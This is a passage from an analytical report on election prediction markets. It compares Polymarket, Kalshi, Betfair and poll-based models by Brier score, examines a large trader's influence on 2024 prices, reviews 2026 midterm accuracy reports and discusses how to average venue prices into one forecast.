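The evidence for this is mixed:

- On 62 of the last 65 days, the prices of Harris and Trump contracts did not add up to $1. A difference of a cent or two would not have covered the fees and the spread, so many of these days may have offered no profit. Polymarket's and Kalshi's contracts also had different settlement rules.
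- 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets tended to reverse one day's price change on the next. Overreaction would cause this, but so would using the last trade as the price, because it moves between the buying and selling prices even without news.
- Contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7 points and a Republican win by 6 to 7 points sometimes moved in the same direction. Both cannot pay out, but both can become more likely at once, for example if traders come to think that a very close result is less likely.

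The weak link between daily changes is harder to explain away, though the time of day at which each platform's closing price was taken would matter a great deal. Prices can also stay close together even when their daily changes are only weakly linked. In Aktuğ and Torul's data, Polymarket's price level had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.95 with the other venues' levels, while the correlation between their five-minute changes was almost zero. Prices that rarely change will seldom change in the same five minutes, even if they eventually reach the same level.

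### Why one result cannot rank the forecasts

Crane and Strumpf scored the presidential forecasts for the last month of the campaign by their Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | Two states only |
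| Silver Bulletin (poll-based model) | 0.241 | Not included |
| The Economist (poll-based model) | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| FiveThirtyEight (poll-based model) | 0.252 | 0.230 |

The national column ranks the forecasters only by the probability they gave a Trump victory. Because Trump won, each day's score is the square of one minus that probability, so the highest probability gets the best score. If the forecasts had been the same but Harris had won, Polymarket would have come last with a score of about 0.36, behind Kalshi at about 0.33, PredictIt at about 0.28 and the models at about 0.25.

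The 2024 result, like Obama's victory in 2012, is therefore weak evidence of which forecaster to trust. Someone who had thought Polymarket's 59.5% and Kalshi's 57.1% equally likely to be right should have given Polymarket's figure only a 51% chance of being right after the election. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than 2,000 unrelated elections.

Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* does the same calculation for a larger difference between forecasts. Just before the election, real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance of winning, and Metaculus, a site where people make forecasts without staking money, gave him 50%. A reader who was 90% sure that Metaculus was more accurate should still have been 88% sure after Trump won.

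Trump won all seven battleground states, but a national swing moves them together, so their results are closer to one test than to seven. Betfair ranked ahead of Kalshi in the national race but behind it in the states. Crane and Strumpf also calculated what traders would have earned by buying on Kalshi whichever side was underpriced by another forecaster's odds. A trader using Betfair's odds would have made 51 cents per dollar on the national race and lost 36 cents per dollar in the battleground states.

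Races that both parties had a chance of winning provide a better test. In 19 Senate races, Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090, with FiveThirtyEight close behind at 0.094. In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight beat Kalshi by 0.192 to 0.241. Kalshi had opened its contracts on those districts only six days before the election, and they attracted just $236,000 in total.

### A large trader and the venues that followed

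The forecasts were not independent. From mid-October, a French trader called Théo bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts. According to a post on Astral Codex Ten, Polymarket had normally put Trump's chance about 4 points higher than Metaculus did, and the gap reached 13 points at the height of Théo's buying. The other real-money markets rose too, presumably because traders bought Trump contracts wherever they were cheaper. The post estimates that Polymarket would have put Trump's chance at about 54% without Théo.

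That estimate assumes the old difference from Metaculus would have continued. Théo had also commissioned private polls, so his purchases may have carried information. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate the effect, but they warn against treating the agreement between Polymarket, Betfair, Kalshi and the bookmakers as four independent observations.

Théo's buying also affects how to interpret the information shares for the final month. If other venues follow a large trader's purchases and the price stays high until the election, the method gives a higher information share to the venue where the rise began, whether the trader knew something or only had money and confidence.

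### The 2026 midterms

Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reported that people had bet more than $1.48 billion on the midterm elections of November 2026. The markets correctly favoured the Democrats to win both houses of Congress, but they called some races wrong, including Democrat Annie Andrews's win in South Carolina. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's forecasts were about 98% accurate. Without a definition of accuracy, that figure has the same problem as the 93% for PredictIt, since most seats are easy to call.

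The New York Times found that the markets did no better than statistical forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better close to election day, when polls and forecasts had gone stale, according to the passage quoted in *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (Political Wire, 2026). *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that the analysis ranked Morris's own forecasts above both Kalshi and Polymarket for calibration. *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that a week before the Times analysis, the Wall Street Journal had pointed to surprises in that year's elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

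None of these comparisons includes Betfair or any other betting exchange, so they don't help in choosing between a prediction market and an exchange. They can help somewhat in choosing between a market and a model.

### Choosing one price, an average or a range

Someone who wanted a forecast on November 4, 2024 could have used Polymarket's 57%, averaged it with Kalshi's 51% to get 54%, or reported a range of 51% to 57%.

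There is little reason to rely on the leading venue, because the lead changed several times in 2024 and researchers could measure it only afterwards. A venue can also move first and still be inaccurate. If it always moved five minutes before its rivals but stayed 6 points too high, it would still have a large information share. The leader is most useful in the first minutes after major news, as on the evening of July 13, when the bookmakers' odds were out of date.

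The average of two venues' prices always has a slightly better Brier score than picking one venue at random would give on average. The improvement is the square of half the gap between the prices. With prices of 57% and 51%, it is 0.03², or 0.0009, whoever wins.

Averaging would help more if the venues' errors were unrelated and partly cancelled out. Suppose each of three prices is typically 4 points from the true chance. Averaging them reduces the typical error to 2.3 points if the errors are unrelated, but only to 3.7 if they have a correlation of 0.8. In 2024, traders on each venue watched the other venues' prices closely, so the typical error was probably closer to 3.7. If Théo pushed Polymarket's price too high and the other prices followed, the average was also too high.

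Equal weights are the safest choice for averaging the venues' prices. Weighting Polymarket ($3.6 billion) and Kalshi ($250 million) by trading volume would have given Polymarket about 93% of the weight and produced an average of 56.6%. Clinton and Huang found that high volume did not make contracts more accurate, and the information shares are too uncertain to serve as weights. Bookmakers' odds mostly follow the exchanges, so bookmakers should count as one venue, with their margins removed.

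A range shows the disagreement but understates the uncertainty. In the last month of the campaign, Polymarket, Betfair, Kalshi and the bookmakers all averaged between 57% and 60%, while the three poll-based models averaged 50% or 51%, so the markets' range would have excluded all three models.

For most purposes, the best choice is an equal average of the midpoints, corrected for fees and reported with the range, excluding any venue whose price is stale or clearly held in place by one trader. The range matters most when it includes the threshold for a decision. A company that would prepare for a Trump presidency only if the chance was above 55% would have prepared based on Polymarket's price but not Kalshi's. The average of 54% was too close to that threshold to show whether the company should prepare.
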